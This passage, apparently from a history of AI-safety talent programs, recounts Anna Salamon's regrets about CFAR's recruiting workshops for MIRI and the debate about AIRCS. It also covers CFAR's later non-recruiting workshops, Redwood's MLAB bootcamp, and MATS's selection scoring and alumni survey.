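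She explained why in *Comment reply*, a June 2022 essay that she labeled "personal guesswork". CFAR had tended to keep a class if the staff found it convincing and participants liked it and seemed changed by it. It had not checked often enough whether the class helped anyone make progress on a problem outside the workshop. Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the teaching honest, but it would take years to tell whether a technique had made AI safer. The staff could see much sooner whether the technique made people consider a career in AI safety or seem likely to defer to MIRI.

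Salamon's main example was a technique she had invented called internal double crux, in which one person takes both sides of the conversation, one for what they believe in the abstract and the other for what they really expect to happen. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They may accept that a proof is correct and still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they keep questioning themselves until they do.

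She led many people through a 90-minute exercise that applied this to AI risk, and gave the technique a prominent place at both AIRCS and the summer program. A significant reason was that it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. Looking back, she thought it had often let people argue themselves out of doubts that were correct but hard to put into words. One man, whom she called Bob, had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he was no longer very worried about the burnout and went back to the work. He burned out again about a year later.

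Bob might have gone back without the session. Salamon was generalizing from several similar stories, not from a study. Her account is better evidence of why she promoted the technique than of how it affected people.

Salamon also regretted the workshops because of MIRI's secrecy. The staff could not describe the private research, so she tried to make AIRCS impressive and show off their thinking, so that participants could judge indirectly whether MIRI might be good at it. This meant participants were judging MIRI partly by a performance. She still thought that some programs supporting MIRI's research had been fruitful, and that Focusing had earned some of its reputation at CFAR by helping with actual research.

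In December 2025 Salamon added in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she had been constantly frightened about AI in those years. She had paid most attention to participants who were good at mathematics or computer science and thought in "MIRI-ish ways", or who seemed likely to give money or organize other alumni. She had been too tired to take much interest in people whose skills CFAR lacked, although AIRCS staff had told participants that useful ideas might come from any field.

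### CFAR without the recruiting

CFAR resumed workshops slowly. In the spring of 2022, Salamon tried small workshops meant to keep people focused on the outside world rather than their own minds. That fall, CFAR held free, experimental workshops in Prague and raised the possibility of more in California the next spring. Its next full workshop took place three years later, after a small trial at a summer camp that CFAR described in *June 2025 Experimental Miniworkshop*. The full workshop was its first mainline workshop since 2022, according to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*. CFAR scheduled another near Austin for January 2026 and announced one in the Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

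The new workshops take about two-thirds of their material from the old mainline workshops and are not a new version of AIRCS. They last four and a half days, with about 25 participants and five instructors. Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income, and can ask for financial aid. All the instructors work part-time. Salamon wrote that CFAR was no longer trying to recruit people to AI safety, although a large majority of its donations before 2020 had come from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or might help in other ways. If the new workshops can't cover their costs, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to recruiting.

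When CFAR announced new workshops in 2025, commenters argued about the old ones. A former member of the AIRCS staff wrote that AIRCS had explicitly been a recruiting program for MIRI and part of a long job interview, with about a quarter of the time spent on circling. The staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, to reject them. This could feel callous, and the staff discussed it at the time, but the writer thought they had handled it well on the whole. Most participants had a good experience, and as far as the writer knew, the others felt they had wasted their time but did not feel harmed.

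ArthurRainbow had worried about this mixture of candor and assessment. The former staff member also remembered that MIRI's website openly stated the recruiting purpose. The current page describes the goal as providing a place to gather for discussion and an introduction to some thinking tools, so applicants who read only that description could have missed the recruiting purpose.

Duncan Sabien was much harsher about CFAR's workshops in general. He wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had often kept their own aims to themselves. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, but he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops. He felt unable to give details. Salamon denied neglecting participants' welfare and said she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them to AI safety. Another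 commenter pointed out that disclosing a conflict of interest does not usually make people less biased.

CFAR also warns people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not attend. Salamon knew of two full episodes at or shortly after a workshop, among roughly 1,800 people who had attended events of four and a half days or more. She knew of one other, in someone who had accepted a place but not yet attended, and offered it as a rough comparison. Without knowing how many people were waiting to attend, nobody can tell whether the workshops raised the risk.

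### Shlegeris's bootcamp

By October 2021, Buck Shlegeris, who had handled admissions for AIRCS, was chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a Berkeley laboratory with ten staff that worked on applied alignment. Paul Christiano was on its board. The next month, in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka invited applications for three weeks of intensive training in machine learning engineering. Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. Like AIRCS, the bootcamp was free and covered participants' expenses.

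The organizers expected about 20 participants at the January 2022 bootcamp and got 28. By May, several of them were working full-time on alignment, and Redwood Research was planning a second bootcamp for about 40 people. The bootcamp taught people to work with modern machine learning, which was close to the opposite of what MIRI had wanted programmers for in 2018. Shlegeris had a role in both programs, but that doesn't show he modeled one on the other. CFAR's own workshops are the only later program whose organizer clearly describes taking something from this period, and part of what Salamon took was a list of mistakes to avoid.

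### MATS

By 2026 a much larger program, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), was training people for AI safety research. MATS places fellows with established researchers who supervise them. Viktoriya got into the program after giving up on MIRI. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who had both written posts during the 2019 writing day, were mentors there in the summer of 2023. Despite these personal links, MATS is not known to have borrowed its design from AIRCS or the summer program.

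| | AIRCS | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four days | Three months in summer 2023 |
| Size | About 15 participants per workshop | About 120 fellows in summer 2026 |
| Teaching | Classes and conversation, mostly with MIRI and CFAR staff | Research under about 100 mentors |
| Selection | A short form and a conversation; job applicants also took tests and interviews | Three stages, with about 2,200 applicants |
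| Follow-up | Counts of jobs and internships by MIRI and CFAR | Alumni survey with 123 replies in 2025 |

The difference in scale is greater than a headcount shows. The 240 AIRCS places of 2018 and 2019 amount to 960 days of attendance. If the 2026 program was as long as the one in 2023, its 120 fellows together spent more than ten times as many days in it. It had nearly as many mentors as fellows, so each fellow could also get far more individual supervision.

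About 5% of applicants got an offer from MATS in summer 2026. In the first stage, a language model screened out people who clearly fell short. In the second, language models scored the remaining applications against set criteria. For empirical research, the largest part of the score was for research skills:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical score was for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. Mathematics therefore made up only 7% of the total, though MATS also had a separate track for theory. MATS reduced the research score by up to 40% if an applicant's experience was far from the work they wanted to do. Someone with otherwise full marks whose experience was in a distant field would get 0.80 instead of 1. About 600 people reached the third stage, in which they applied to particular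 mentors or groups, who ranked them.

Shlegeris could take a chance on ArthurRainbow, who knew little about AI safety, because a mistake would waste only four days and a flight. A poor choice at MATS would take up months of a mentor's time. MATS also addressed ArthurRainbow's main complaint. AIRCS had not kept what participants disclosed separate from its assessments of them. In 2023, MATS recognized that fellows might hide their problems from mentors who were assessing them, so it offered coaches who kept what they heard out of the assessments.

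MATS's alumni survey is more detailed than anything CFAR published about AIRCS, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Alumni chose whether to reply, and successful ones were probably more likely to. MATS's summary says that 50 to 80% or more work at AI safety organizations, which is inconsistent with its figures of 83 to 100% for individual groups. Both ranges are far above the 5% of AIRCS places that had led to a job or internship by December 2019, but MATS chose people who were already applying to do safety research and counted only those who replied. MATS advises treating the survey results as an upper limit on the program's effect.

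The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them, the question that Soares and a participant had argued about after the 2015 summer program. The most common answer was greater skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).
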